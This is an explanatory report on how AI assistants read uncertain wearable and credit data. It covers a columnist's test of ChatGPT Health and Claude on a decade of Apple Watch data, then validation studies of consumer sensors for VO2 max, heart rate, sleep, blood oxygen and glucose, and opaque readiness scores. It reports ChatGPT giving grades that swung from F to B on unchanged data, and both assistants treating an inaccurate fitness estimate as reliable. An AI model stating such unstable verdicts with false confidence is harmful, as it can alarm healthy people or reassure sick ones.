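# How an AI assistant should handle uncertain measurements: from sensor error to stated confidence and advice

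## How a measurement reaches the assistant

AI assistants built on language models now answer questions about a person's heart, sleep or credit using numbers they did not measure and cannot check. A watch estimates fitness from pulse and movement, a ring sorts the night into sleep stages, and a credit bureau reduces years of payments to a score. The assistant receives only the resulting number, with no indication of whether it is accurate to 1% or to 20%. An assistant that handles such numbers well draws no stronger conclusion than they support and tells the person how certain that conclusion is. The problem is easiest to study in consumer health devices, because researchers can check a watch against laboratory equipment, but it arises wherever an assistant reads the output of an algorithm it cannot inspect.

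### A decade of watch data and a failing grade

In January 2026 Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at The Washington Post, gave ChatGPT 29 million steps and 6 million heartbeat measurements that his Apple Watch had recorded over a decade. He used ChatGPT Health, a new part of the chatbot that reads medical records and fitness data, which OpenAI had just opened to a small group of early users. OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), listed interpreting wearable data among the tasks people needed help with and ruled out using it for diagnosis or treatment.

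Fowler described what happened next in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *I let ChatGPT analyze a decade of my Apple Watch data*. He first asked for recommendations and red flags. ChatGPT praised his sleep and activity and pointed to a "notable increase" in his resting heart rate. He then asked for simple scores for heart health and longevity, and got an F. When he objected, ChatGPT apologized, called the grades a "blunt, heuristic readout from device-only data", and said his medical records would improve them. After he connected the records, the F became a D. He asked again and got a C, and as he kept asking, the grade varied between F and B.

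Fowler's doctor rejected the F, saying his risk of a heart attack was so low that his insurer probably would not pay for an extra fitness test to prove the chatbot wrong. Eric Topol, a cardiologist at the Scripps Research Institute who also studies medical AI, called the analysis "baseless". He objected that much of the bad grade came from the watch's estimate of VO2 max, the most oxygen a body can use during exercise, even though ChatGPT had Fowler's weight, blood pressure and cholesterol. Independent researchers have found that the watch's VO2 max estimates are 13% too low on average. Topol also objected to the analysis's reliance on heart-rate variability, the variation in the time between beats, which he considers too fuzzy to be the main basis for any verdict. He was also concerned that the swings in the grade could frighten healthy people and reassure sick ones.

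Claude, Anthropic's assistant, did somewhat better on the same kind of data. It gave Fowler a C, and when asked again, its grades stayed between C and B-. But it also treated the VO2 max estimate as accurate, and graded that part D+. Neither assistant suggested the blood panel that Fowler's doctor ordered, which included lipoprotein(a), a risk factor for heart disease. Both gave him a grade but declined to predict the age at which he might die.

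OpenAI replied that it could not reproduce the wild swings. It said that ChatGPT might weigh the connected sources slightly differently from one conversation to the next, and that it was working to make answers more stable before a wider release. Anthropic said that chatbot output naturally varies and that Claude can offer only general context for health data. Apple said that it had not worked directly with either company, had validated its fitness measures, and keeps improving its heart-rate measurements.

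This is one man's test of one account, so it cannot show how often such grades go wrong. The doctor was also answering a slightly different question from the one Fowler had put to ChatGPT, because a person can have poor aerobic fitness and still be at low risk of a heart attack. The swing from F to B is harder to explain away, since the watch data stayed the same between repeats and the variation therefore came from the assistant. Fowler had to ask many times to find that spread because no single answer indicated it.

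### From the body to the answer

Between Fowler's heart and his grade lay a chain of steps:

body → sensor → upstream model → app → assistant → person

A watch's VO2 max figure is a good example to follow from sensor to assistant. Laboratories measure VO2 max with a treadmill and a mask that captures the breath. A watch instead shines light into the skin of the wrist, records how much comes back as the blood pulses, and records the movement of the arm. Neither signal measures oxygen use, so it has to be inferred.

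The upstream model is the algorithm, usually proprietary, that turns raw signals or records into the number the assistant receives. The assistant doesn't get the raw signal, which may contain clues that a particular reading was bad, such as signs of a loose strap or a minute of noise. It doesn't get the error range either. An algorithm could report oxygen uptake as 38 give or take 5 millilitres per kilogram of body weight per minute, but the assistant receives only the 38.

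The reading next goes to the app or the phone's central health store. On the iPhone this store is Apple Health, which keeps each reading with its unit, its time and the device that produced it. According to OpenAI's help page, *Health in ChatGPT*, people with a WHOOP, Oura or Garmin device connect it to ChatGPT through Apple Health, and ChatGPT receives only the data that the device's own app shares there. Some proprietary scores do not transfer, and others may be calculated differently. Someone can therefore be looking at a sleep score in the Oura app while ChatGPT answers from sleep durations alone, and the mismatch can go unnoticed.

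Software versions cause a subtler loss. When Fowler had ChatGPT chart his resting heart rate over the decade, he saw big swings whenever he got a new watch, and ChatGPT treated them as changes in his heart. Apple's answer was that it keeps improving the measurement. That is probably true, but although every version may be more accurate than the last, a comparison across versions will still mislead. The "notable increase" in resting heart rate that ChatGPT first reported to him might have come from his heart or from a new watch. Apple's format has fields for the source device and its software version, which would help check this, but OpenAI does not state on its help page whether ChatGPT receives them.

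This can happen even without a new device. In October 2026, Google released an app update with better sleep tracking for its Fitbit trackers and Pixel Watch (Li, 2026, *Google Health 5.11 rolling out with Fitbit Air Health Guardian*). If such an update changes how the software labels sleep, a user's September and November sleep data come from different upstream models. An assistant that compares them without knowing this may find a change in sleep that did not happen.

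At the last step, the person gets a letter grade or a paragraph, usually without a list of the inputs behind it or how much each one counted. Fowler had to complain to learn that his F was based on device data alone. OpenAI warns users that connected information may be incomplete or out of date, and its *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) tells them to check important details against the original source. That is sound advice for a medication list, but it does little for a watch's fitness estimate, because the original source is the watch, which will show the same 38.

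A product can show users the uncertainty in a measurement. Oura, which makes a sensor ring, puts the average error of its ovulation estimate at 1.26 days, compared with 3.4 days for counting from past cycles. Its new fertility feature marks medium-, high- and peak-chance days across a ten-day window (Oberoi, 2026, *Oura is making fertility tracking more accurate and Readiness Scores more actionable*). The user can plan around this range, whereas a single predicted date would have hidden the error.

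### Which assistants read such data

By December 2026 several large companies were running chains of this kind. OpenAI opened ChatGPT's health feature to adults in the United States on 23 July, on the web and on iPhones, for both free and paid accounts. An Android version followed in November (Schwartz, 2026, *ChatGPT Health has finally arrived on Android*). It reads data from Health Connect, Google's counterpart to Apple Health, and its rollout is gradual and still limited to the United States (Faisal, 2026, *ChatGPT Health Comes to Android*).

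ChatGPT switched to GPT-6 models for ordinary chats in October, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), so Fowler's grades don't show how much the answers vary now. Since 28 September, users have also been able to select a chart or metric and get an explanation without typing a question, and ChatGPT may send an unprompted update when a new trend appears in someone's Apple Health data. A sudden shift in the readings caused by a new watch could look just like such a trend.

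Earlier in the year, Google replaced the Fitbit app with Google Health and made an AI Health Coach one of its main features (Bhatia, 2026, *I've used Google Health for 2 months*). The coach runs on Google's Gemini models and comes with the Fitbit Edge, a $179.99 tracker that reached shops on 27 October (Rojas, 2026, *Google's Fitbit Edge tracker arrives with Gemini coaching software*). At the start of December, Oura added fertility coaching to its assistant, Oura Advisor. In the same update, it grouped the ten contributors to its Readiness Score, a daily rating from 0 to 100 of how prepared the wearer is for the day, into three categories. The grouping makes a low score easier to trace to a cause, but it doesn't show how accurate each contributor is.

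On 15 November, Apple launched the Apple Health AI Usage Study, an app that uses medical research to answer health questions, with help from OpenEvidence, an AI tool for doctors. Apple plans to recruit 200,000 participants in the United States, according to Landi (2026) in *HLTH26*. They can choose whether to share resting heart rate, sleep and other data from their phones. The study examines the last step in the chain from sensor to user, which is how people respond to the answers. Its aims, listed in ABC News' *Apple launches an AI health chatbot as part of a research study* (2026), are to find out whether people trust the answers, understand them, find them helpful and talk to their doctors more easily afterwards.

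The companies differ in how much of the chain they own. Google and Oura make the sensor, the upstream model and the assistant, so they could pass an error range all the way to the assistant. OpenAI has to work with whatever another company's health store holds. Its features outside health also rely on the output of other companies' models. Since September, for example, paying ChatGPT users in the United States have been able to connect a VantageScore credit score and ask what is affecting it.

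### Wrong, misread and invented inputs

An answer about personal data can fail because the input is wrong, because the model misreads a correct input, or because the model invents data that nobody recorded. If a woman's true VO2 max is 44 and her watch reads 13% low, the assistant receives 38 and grades her too low even if it reasons correctly. Fowler also found ChatGPT misreading his data. It lost track of his age and gender across conversations and sometimes left out recent blood tests that it had access to. His column reports no cases of invented data, such as a blood-pressure reading for a day on which nobody took one.

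A fairly simple way to tell these apart is to replace the suspect number with a laboratory result and ask again. If the answer is now right, the input was at fault. Otherwise, the model is misreading the data. Searching the record for a figure shows whether the model invented it. Fowler did a rough version of the first check when he added his medical records, and the grade rose only from F to D. ChatGPT had better evidence available but relied on the weaker evidence, so the watch's errors probably do not explain the whole failure.

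The discussion below covers wrong and imprecise inputs. More capable models should misread and invent numbers less often, but no model can tell from a reading of 38 alone that the true value is 44. It can only know, or be told, that such readings are often off by several points, and allow for that error in its conclusion. Input quality is how closely the numbers match the quantities they represent, and the assistant should be more confident when input quality is higher and less confident when it is lower.

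### Terms for error and confidence

The vocabulary comes partly from measurement science and partly from statistics.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reference measurement | The accepted best method for a quantity, against which researchers check a device | The treadmill-and-mask test for VO2 max |
| Bias | Error that pushes readings the same way each time and does not average out | A watch shows 38 every month for a person whose true value is 44 |
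| Random error | Error that varies from reading to reading and shrinks when one averages independent readings | Readings of 58, 63, 59 and 60 for a true resting heart rate of 60 |
| Prior | The probability of a claim before a piece of evidence | A 10% chance that someone's resting heart rate has really risen this month |
| Posterior | The probability of the claim after that evidence | A high reading, three times as likely if the rise is real, lifts the 10% to 25% |
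| Stated confidence | The certainty an assistant expresses, as a percentage or in words | "Your resting heart rate has probably risen" |
| Calibration | Agreement between stated confidence and how often the statement is right | Of 100 statements made at 70% confidence, about 70 prove true |

Engineers also use "calibration" to mean adjusting a device against a standard. We call that "instrument calibration" here, because an assistant can be badly overconfident even when the watch it reads is perfectly adjusted.

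Expected calibration error, or ECE, puts a number on miscalibration. One collects many answers whose truth is known, sorts them into groups by stated confidence, and takes the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of right answers. ECE is the average of those gaps, weighted by the size of the groups:

ECE = Σ (n_g / N) × |accuracy_g − confidence_g|

Here n_g is the number of answers in group g and N is the total. Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and gets 70 right, then gives 100 more at 60% and gets 60 right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 20 points and 0, so its ECE is 10 points, or 0.10. The calculation needs a known right answer for every item. A claim such as "your VO2 max is below 40" can be scored because a treadmill test can measure VO2 max, but Fowler's F can't be, because no laboratory can measure a letter grade for heart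 health.

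## How accurate consumer sensors are

How much an assistant can conclude from a VO2 max reading of 38 depends on how far such readings usually are from laboratory results. Researchers have measured the errors of several popular devices. Typical errors range from a few beats per minute for heart rate to more than an hour for sleep duration, and they also vary with the model and the wearer.

### What the sensors detect and what software infers

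A wearable detects much less than its app displays. In *A guide to consumer-grade wearables in cardiovascular clinical care and population health*, Jamieson, Chico and colleagues (2025) report that most of the data come from optical and movement sensors and, on some models, a pair of electrodes. The optical and movement sensors also supply the data for estimating VO2 max. The electrodes pick up the heart's electrical signal, usually in a 30-second recording that the wearer starts by hand.

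Software infers the rest. Pulse rate requires little inference, because the software mainly counts peaks in the optical signal. *Wearable Technologies to Improve Physical Activity, Sedentary Breaks, Training, Sleep, and Safety*, by the wearables group of the European College of Sport Science, notes that even this measurement uses the pulse at the wrist as a proxy for the heartbeat. Sleep stages require more inference, because laboratories define them by brain waves, eye movements and muscle tone, while a watch detects only stillness and pulse. VO2 max is even less directly related to what the watch detects, and its errors are correspondingly large.

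### How a validation study works

A validation study compares a device's readings with reference measurements from the same volunteers. For heart rate or sleep, the volunteers wear the device and the reference equipment at the same time. For VO2 max, which a watch estimates over several outings, they take a laboratory test within about a week of the watch's estimate. The researchers then subtract the reference value from the device's value for each person.

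The mean of these differences is the bias. Their spread gives the limits of agreement, a method that the statisticians Martin Bland and Douglas Altman set out in 1986:

limits of agreement = bias ± 1.96 × standard deviation of the differences

About 95% of the differences lie between the limits if they roughly follow a bell curve. The limits matter more than the bias for interpreting one person's reading. A watch that reads 10 too high for half its wearers and 10 too low for the other half is wrong by 10 for everyone, even though its bias is zero.

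Other summaries are easy to confuse with bias. The mean absolute error averages the size of the errors and ignores their direction, so it is 10 for that watch. The mean absolute percentage error does the same after converting each error to a percentage of the reference value. Correlation is a weaker test because it only shows whether the device's readings rise and fall with the reference, so a watch that reads exactly 10 too high for everyone has a perfect correlation.

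### VO2 max

Apple Watches estimate VO2 max from how heart rate responds to outdoor walks, runs and hikes, combined with speed, elevation, age, sex, height and weight. *Investigating the accuracy of Apple Watch VO2 max measurements* (Lambe, O’Grady and colleagues, 2025) compared those estimates with the treadmill-and-mask test in 30 volunteers in Dublin. Two did not reach a true maximum in the test. For the remaining 28, the laboratory average was 49.4 millilitres per kilogram per minute and the watch average was 43.3, so the watch underestimated VO2 max by about 6 units on average.

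The claim that the watch reads 13% low, which came up in the dispute over Fowler's grade, seems to come from this study. But the study's 13.3% is a mean absolute percentage error, which measures the average size of the errors regardless of direction. The bias works out to about 12% of the laboratory average. The two figures are close only because most of the errors were in the same direction. Calling 13% the bias is therefore only slightly inaccurate, but it obscures how much the error varied from person to person and could lead readers to think that adding 13% would correct a reading.

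Two further studies from the same Dublin group show how misleading that can be. *Accuracy of VO2 max Estimates From Apple Watch Series 10* (Lambe, Schumann and colleagues, 2026) found nearly the same bias and spread in a newer Apple model. *The accuracy of VO2 max, heart rate and energy expenditure measurements* (Lambe, Schumann and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Pixel Watch 3, which estimates VO2 max from outdoor runs. Its bias was only about 1% of the laboratory average, but its mean absolute percentage error was 8.7%, so estimates that were almost exactly right on average were often well off for individuals.

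| Watch | People analysed | Bias (mL/kg/min) | Limits of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Watch Series 7 | 19 | −4.5 | −19.8 to +10.8 |
| Apple Watch, mostly Series 9 and Ultra 2 | 28 | −6.1 | −18.3 to +6.1 |
| Apple Watch Series 10 | 35 | −6.3 | −18.2 to +5.7 |
| Google Pixel Watch 3 | 26 | −0.5 | −12.6 to +11.5 |

The top row comes from *Assessing the Accuracy of Smartwatch-Based Estimation of Maximum Oxygen Uptake* (Caserman, Yum and colleagues, 2024). The limits are calculated here from the bias and standard deviation in that paper. Because limits calculated this way come from the data points themselves, they would contain nearly all of those points however inaccurate the watch was. Caserman, Yum and colleagues were therefore wrong to take it as a sign of good agreement that all their points fell within the limits. Their reference test used an exercise bike, which usually gives lower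 values than a treadmill, so a treadmill test might have shown a larger bias.

If the limits from the 28 Dublin volunteers applied to a reading of 38, the true value would lie between about 32 and 56, which could describe either an unfit adult or a keen runner. The Series 10 study shows the same problem with fitness bands, which rank people against others of their age and sex. The watch put 5 of 35 people in the right band, 12 in a neighbouring one and 18 at least two bands away. The Pixel did better, with 8 of 26 in the right band and only 4 misplaced by two or more.

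These volunteers were mostly young and very fit, which probably matters for the bias. In the Series 10 study, the watch read 7.8 low for the 25 fittest people and 2.4 low for the other 10. It also read lower for women than for men, but 16 of the 18 women were in the fitter group, against 9 of the 17 men, and the sample is too small to separate the two effects. Caserman and colleagues noticed that the Series 7 tended to read too high in people with poor fitness. An algorithm that pulls every estimate towards an average would produce this pattern, as Lambe and colleagues suggest. Adding 6 to an unfit person's reading of 38 could therefore make the error worse. Only a treadmill test could show how fit Fowler is, and so whether his own reading was too low.

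The errors are large by medical standards. A rise of 3.5 units is associated with about an 11% lower risk of death, and the limits for the Series 10 reach 12 units either side of the bias. The errors are similar to those of the step tests and gentle treadmill tests that clinics use when a patient cannot exercise to exhaustion, for which Lambe and colleagues cite limits of about 11 units either way. The watch and the clinic tests both extrapolate from easy exercise, and people's hearts respond to it in very different ways. The watch also does not account for a heavy backpack, a hot day or a strong coffee, any of which can raise the heart rate and make a fit person look unfit.

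### Heart rate, its variability and energy use

Wearables measure heart rate more accurately than other metrics. In the Pixel study, 33 people wore the watch and a Polar chest strap, which picks up the heart's electrical signal, while they ran to exhaustion on a treadmill. The watch read 2.4 beats per minute low on average, and its mean absolute percentage error was 2.7%.

The limits of agreement were wide, from 24 beats per minute too low to 20 too high. In two people, the watch differed from the strap by up to 61. When Lambe and colleagues left those two out, the limits narrowed to 12 too low and 8 too high. So the usual error in exercise is small, but a watch can occasionally lose the pulse for a while. A single alarming peak during a run may be such a failure, even though the average error wouldn't lead you to expect one.

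The optical signal is cleaner at rest because the arm is still. The best figures come from rings worn overnight. *Smart Ring in Clinical Medicine* (Gong, Bang and colleagues, 2025), a review of 107 studies, cites an r² of 0.996 for heart rate, where 1 would mean a perfect linear relationship between the ring's readings and the reference readings. A constant bias doesn't affect correlation, so this is weaker evidence of accuracy than limits of agreement would be. Brands also define "resting heart rate" differently. According to Jamieson and colleagues, Garmin samples it every 15 seconds, Apple every 5 minutes and Withings every 10 minutes.

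Measuring heart-rate variability takes more precision than measuring heart rate. Software can measure a pulse of 60 by counting 60 beats in a minute, but for variability it has to time each beat to within thousandths of a second. The same ring research gave an r² of 0.980 for variability, which is still very high. Companies also use the name "heart-rate variability" for different quantities, which is a bigger difficulty for an assistant. Apple and Samsung report the standard deviation of the intervals between beats (SDNN), while Fitbit, Oura and Whoop report the root mean square of the differences between successive intervals (RMSSD).

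Heart rate variability readings depend on the formula used. Four intervals between heartbeats of 1,000, 1,040, 980 and 1,020 milliseconds have a standard deviation, the measure Apple Watch reports, of about 26 milliseconds. The differences between successive intervals are 40, −60 and 40 milliseconds, and their root mean square, the measure Fitbit reports, is about 48 milliseconds. Someone who switches from an Apple Watch to a Fitbit could therefore see their variability jump without any change in their heart. Brands also measure at different times, some only during sleep and others also at rest during the day. An assistant needs to know the formula and the time of measurement before it compares a reading with any published norm.

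Energy expenditure is one of the least reliable numbers on a watch. No sensor detects calories, so software estimates them from pulse, movement and body size. In 30 people whose treadmill sessions used about 173 kilocalories each, the Pixel Watch 3 read 8 kilocalories too low on average. For individual sessions, the limits of agreement ran from 73 kilocalories too low to 56 too high, or roughly −42% to +32% of the average session. The mean absolute percentage error was 15%, but it ranged from 2% to 49% between people. Someone who uses this figure to decide how much to eat may be relying on a number that is off by a third.

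### Why 95% sensitivity says little about wakefulness

The reference measurement for sleep is polysomnography, which records brain waves, eye movements and muscle tone overnight in a laboratory. A technician divides the recording into 30-second epochs and labels each one as wakefulness, light sleep, deep sleep or REM (rapid eye movement) sleep. Researchers compare a consumer device's label for each epoch with the technician's.

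Sensitivity is the share of true sleep epochs that the device labels as sleep, and specificity is the share of true waking epochs that it labels as waking. Manufacturers and headline writers tend to quote sensitivity, which is nearly always above 90%. A device can reach that figure by labelling almost every epoch as sleep.

An eight-hour night has 960 epochs. Suppose the sleeper is awake for 96 of them, or 48 minutes, and the watch has 95% sensitivity and 50% specificity:

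| | Laboratory: asleep | Laboratory: awake |
|---|---|---|
| Watch: asleep | 821 | 48 |
| Watch: awake | 43 | 48 |

The watch labels 869 of the 960 epochs correctly, or 90.5%. Labeling every epoch as sleep would score 90%. The watch detects only half of the waking epochs, and only about half of the epochs it labels as waking are correct. Yet its total sleep time for the night is wrong by less than three minutes, because the 43 sleep epochs it labels as waking nearly offset the 48 waking epochs it labels as sleep.

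Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would arise by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The brick has a kappa of 0. The watch would agree with the laboratory on 82% of epochs by chance alone, so its kappa is about 0.46. By convention, researchers call values from 0.41 to 0.60 moderate and from 0.61 to 0.80 substantial.

Real devices come close to this example. *Accuracy of Three Commercial Wearable Devices for Sleep Tracking in Healthy Adults* (Robbins, Weaver and colleagues, 2024) reports on 35 healthy people aged 20 to 50 who wore an Oura Ring, a Fitbit and an Apple Watch together for one night in a Boston hospital. All three devices detected at least 95% of the sleeping epochs, but they detected only 69% (Oura), 68% (Fitbit) and 52% (Apple) of the waking ones. When they reported waking, they were right 51% to 62% of the time.

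Sleep trackers make more errors when the wearer spends more time awake. *Evaluating reliability in wearable devices for sleep staging* (Birrer, Elgendi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 35 studies and found that devices correctly distinguished sleep from waking in 87% of epochs on average. In the one study that recorded a full 24 hours, the two devices were correct in 54% and 64% of epochs. A tracker can easily record an hour of reading on the sofa as a nap.

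### Sleep duration and sleep stages

For healthy sleepers, consumer devices measure total sleep time fairly well on average. In the Boston study, each device's average was within 10 minutes of the laboratory's figure of a little over seven hours. The devices were less accurate on sleep stages. The Apple Watch underestimated deep sleep by 43 minutes and overestimated light sleep by 45 minutes. The Fitbit underestimated deep sleep by 15 minutes.

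The Oura Ring's average for deep sleep matched the laboratory's exactly, at 95 minutes, but its figures for individual people often did not. Its intraclass correlation with the laboratory was only 0.32, where 1 would mean that both gave each person the same figure. The correlations for the other two devices were 0.36 and 0.13. An assistant that tells someone they had too little deep sleep last night is relying on an individual figure, which these devices often get wrong.

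Two technicians scoring the same recording give the same label about 80% of the time, so part of any device's apparent error comes from the reference labels. This is a fair defence of the Oura, which labelled 76% of epochs correctly across the four categories, but it does little to excuse a watch that misses half the deep sleep.

Estimates of total sleep time are also less accurate in a less healthy group. Schyvens, Peters and colleagues tested six watches and bands on 62 adults in Antwerp, some with suspected sleep apnea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops (*A performance validation of six commercial wrist-worn wearable sleep-tracking devices*, 2025). The devices detected 92% to 96% of sleep (sensitivity) but only 29% to 52% of wakefulness (specificity), and they overestimated sleep by 6 to 40 minutes on average. The Apple Watch had the narrowest limits of agreement, from 38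 minutes too little to 78 too much. The Fitbit Sense had the smallest bias, but its limits ran from 125 minutes too little to 137 too much.

### Why two studies rank the same devices differently

Lee, Cho and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy of 11 Wearable, Nearable, and Airable Consumer Sleep Trackers*, compared 11 products in 75 people in South Korea. Besides watches and a ring, they tested a mattress pad, two bedside radar devices and three phone apps. The spread was enormous. One app, Pillow, labelled 59% of epochs as deep sleep when the true share was 11%. The study included the same three models as the one in Boston, but they came out in a different order:

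| Device | Kappa for four stages, Boston (people) | Kappa for four stages, South Korea (people) |
|---|---|---|
| Oura Ring Gen3 | 0.65 (35) | 0.35 (53) |
| Apple Watch Series 8 | 0.60 (29) | 0.30 (26) |
| Fitbit Sense 2 | 0.55 (33) | 0.42 (26) |

The Fitbit detected 68% of waking epochs in Boston but only 27% in South Korea. Differences between the participants probably explain much of the general drop in scores. Those in Boston had passed a screening for sleep disorders, while everyone in South Korea had complaints about their sleep and half were hospital patients already due for a sleep study.

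But it does not explain the change in order. Lee and colleagues also report results separately for people who slept for more than 85% of their time in bed and for people with little or no apnea, and in both groups the Fitbit still ranks above the Oura, and the Oura above the Apple Watch. The choice of statistic does not explain the change either. Lee and colleagues rank devices by the F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of the device's labels that are right and weights all four stages equally, but kappa puts these three devices in the same order.

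Differences in method are a better guess. Every participant in Boston wore all three devices, but in South Korea the Fitbit and the Apple Watch went to different people because participants could not wear all four watches at once. The South Korean comparison therefore mixes differences between devices with differences between wearers. The software may also have differed. The Boston ring ran version 2.0 of Oura's sleep algorithm, while Lee and colleagues froze all software after an update on 1 March 2023.

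The form of the data may also matter. Oura gave the Boston researchers its labels in 30-second epochs. Lee and colleagues downloaded most of their data through the manufacturers' apps and websites, and at least one earlier study of an Oura ring had data only in five-minute blocks. If theirs were as coarse, short awakenings would have disappeared before the comparison. They asked only Asleep for raw data, and its app, SleepRoutine, came first overall. So in both studies, the maker of the top-ranked product had supplied its data directly. Finer data will match a 30-second reference better, so this need not mean any manipulation.

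In the Antwerp results, the Apple Watch came first with a kappa of 0.53, ahead of an older Fitbit Sense at 0.42. With 20 to 50 people per device, it is not very surprising that the order changes from study to study. An assistant has better grounds for saying that all these devices detect waking poorly than for telling someone which one to trust.

### Patients from sleep clinics

Sleep trackers are least accurate for people who sleep badly, who have the most reason to ask an assistant about their sleep. A person with insomnia may lie still for an hour trying to fall asleep, and a movement sensor records much the same signal as it would during sleep.

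Guo, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Validity and clinical utility of a wrist-worn device against polysomnography*, tested a Huawei watch on 98 patients at a sleep clinic in Beijing. The watch had a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 44%. Polysomnography recorded an average of 59 minutes awake after patients first fell asleep, while the watch recorded 22. The watch labelled 90% of epochs correctly in patients whose results were normal and 83% in those with insomnia. Its agreement with polysomnography on REM sleep was hardly better than chance (kappa 0.12).

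Individual errors can be larger still. In *Validity of Two Consumer Multisport Activity Tracker and One Accelerometer against Polysomnography*, Budig, Stoohs and Keiner (2022) tested a Garmin watch on 49 patients with suspected sleep disorders and found a mean absolute error of 85 minutes in sleep time. If such a patient asks whether they are really sleeping as badly as they feel, a watch reading of seven hours is poor evidence against their own account.

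### Blood oxygen, skin tone and glucose

A wearable estimates blood oxygen from the light that returns to its sensor. Blood that carries more oxygen absorbs less red light, so software can infer the oxygen level by comparing how much light the blood absorbs at different colours. In Budig and colleagues' patients, blood-oxygen readings from the two sports watches had a correlation above 0.92 with the laboratory's, but this doesn't show how closely the readings agreed. The normal range is only a few percentage points wide, so an error of two or three points could make a normal level look worrying or hide a low one.

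Skin tone is a particular concern because the pigment melanin also absorbs light. Robbins and colleagues warn that optical signals can vary in people with darker skin. They cite Fawzy and colleagues (2022), who studied racial and ethnic differences in the accuracy of pulse oximeters, the fingertip devices hospitals use, among COVID-19 patients. The same physics applies to a watch's heart rate, sleep stage and oxygen readings.

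It is hard to tell from these studies how large the effect is in current watches, because they included so few people with dark skin. Researchers record skin tone on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I (very pale) to type VI (deeply pigmented). In the three Dublin studies, none of the 99 people with a recorded type had type V or VI. The Boston sleep study had five people with type V and none with type VI. The error figures in this section therefore describe light-skinned wearers best, and an assistant should not assume they apply equally well to everyone.

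Glucose sensors have a similar problem with range. The usual kind, a patch with a thin filament, detects glucose in the fluid just under the skin. Software uses this to estimate the level in the blood, which changes several minutes earlier. Makers designed these sensors mainly for people with diabetes, whose glucose can swing by hundreds of milligrams per decilitre, so an error of 15 or 20 rarely affects how a reading is interpreted. In someone without diabetes, a fasting level below 100 is normal and one from 100 to 125 suggests prediabetes, so the same error can move a healthy person's reading into the prediabetes range.

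Sensors that don't pierce the skin measure glucose even less directly. Gong and colleagues describe one that estimates it from the body's resistance to a weak electrical current. Its readings came within 20 milligrams per decilitre of the reference 84% of the time. For a person whose true fasting level is 90, a reading of 110 would still fall within that range, and about one reading in six would be off by more than 20.

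### Small samples, company ties and replaced models

Nearly all of these studies are small, and most tested healthy people. In Birrer and colleagues' review, 25 of the 35 sleep studies included only healthy participants. *Accuracy of Fitbit Charge 4, Garmin Vivosmart 4, and WHOOP Versus Polysomnography* (Schyvens, Van Oost and colleagues, 2024), an earlier review, found only eight studies of these three popular devices, with between 2 and 53 participants. For the Fitbit, specificity ranged from 49% to 73% across three studies. In samples this small, a few bad sleepers can change a device's score.

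Missing data shrink the samples further. In the Boston study, the Apple Watch recorded nothing usable for 6 of 35 people, although the researchers had charged and set it up. In Antwerp, Garmin data were missing or incomplete for 18 of 43 people. If devices fail more often on people who are hard to measure accurately, the published figures overstate the devices' accuracy.

Asleep, the company that makes SleepRoutine, is the first affiliation listed on the 11-device comparison that ranked its app first. The study had safeguards, including two technicians who scored each night independently, and SleepRoutine's lead was large. But because the maker's own staff helped write the paper, an assistant shouldn't rely on the ranking until an independent study has confirmed it.

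By the time a study is published, the device it tested is often no longer sold. Guo and colleagues recruited their patients between 2021 and 2023 and published in September 2025. The Dublin group tested the Pixel Watch 3 between February and August 2025 and published in September 2026, when they knew of no validation of the newest Apple, Google or Garmin models. They put the share of consumer wearables with even one validated metric at 11%. A new model may well be better, but similar results for three generations of Apple Watch suggest that VO2 max estimates, at least, do not improve quickly. Until someone tests the new model, it is more sensible to assume it has its predecessor's error than to assume it has none.

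### Typical errors by metric

Most of these studies took one reading or one night of data per person, so they tested levels rather than trends. Lambe and colleagues knew of no independent test of whether an Apple Watch follows changes in a person's VO2 max over time. The last column below is therefore a judgement that assumes the device and its software stay the same.

| Metric | Typical bias | Typical spread | Level or trend more dependable |
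|---|---|---|---|
| VO2 max | Apple Watch about 6 mL/kg/min low in fit adults; Pixel Watch 3 about 0.5 low | Limits about 12 either side of the bias | Probably trend, but untested |
| Heart rate at rest | Probably small | r² of 0.996 for a ring | Both good |
| Heart rate in hard exercise | 2 beats per minute low | −24 to +20, or −12 to +8 without two failed recordings | Level, apart from brief failures |
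| Heart-rate variability | Depends on formula and time of measurement | r² of 0.980 for a ring | Trend |
| Energy use in a workout | 8 kcal low in a session of 173 | −73 to +56 kcal | Trend, over many sessions |
| Sleep duration | Within 10 minutes in healthy sleepers; 6 to 40 minutes too long in a mixed group | −38 to +78 minutes at best | Trend, over weeks |
| Time awake after falling asleep | 12 to 48 minutes too short in a mixed group | −75 to +32 minutes for the Apple Watch | Trend, weakly |
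| Deep sleep | From 43 minutes too short to 44 too long, depending on the device | About an hour either way for the better devices | Trend, for large and lasting changes only |
| Blood oxygen | Can vary with skin tone | Correlation above 0.92 in 49 patients | Probably trend |
| Glucose without diabetes | Varies with the sensor | 84% of readings within 20 mg/dL for one sensor that does not pierce the skin | Probably trend |

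## Scores from models that cannot be inspected

Every error range in the table above comes from comparing a device with a reference measurement. A readiness score cannot be checked this way, because no laboratory measures readiness. Other scores can be checked against facts, such as whether a patient developed sepsis or whether a student wrote an essay, but their makers do not publish the weights and can change them in a software update. An assistant has to judge such a score from outside tests, which may have used an older version or a different population.

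### Readiness, recovery and stress scores

A composite wearable score combines several measurements into one number, usually between 0 and 100, which the maker presents as the wearer's readiness, recovery or stress. In 2025, ten large makers offered at least fourteen such scores. Twelve of the scores used heart-rate variability, eleven used resting heart rate, ten used physical activity and ten used sleep duration.

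Makers disclose these ingredients and often the comparison period, such as Polar's 28-day baseline, but none publishes its full formula. WHOOP comes closest, since heart-rate variability is known to make up about 85% of its Recovery score. *Heart rate variability–guided endurance training*, a 2026 review, still describes the weights as largely undisclosed and independent validation as limited.

The same number can also mean different things on different devices. A score of 66 is "fair" for Oura's Readiness, "moderate" for Garmin's Training Readiness and "high" for Fitbit's Daily Readiness. An assistant that is told only that someone's readiness is 66 can't tell whether the device's maker considers this good.

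The inputs to these scores also overlap. A bad night usually lowers heart-rate variability, so a score that includes both sleep and variability may count that night against the wearer twice. If an assistant then lists the low score, the short night and the low variability as three warning signs, it has counted the same night at least twice. Some scores also drop after a hard workout, even if the body has already recovered from it.

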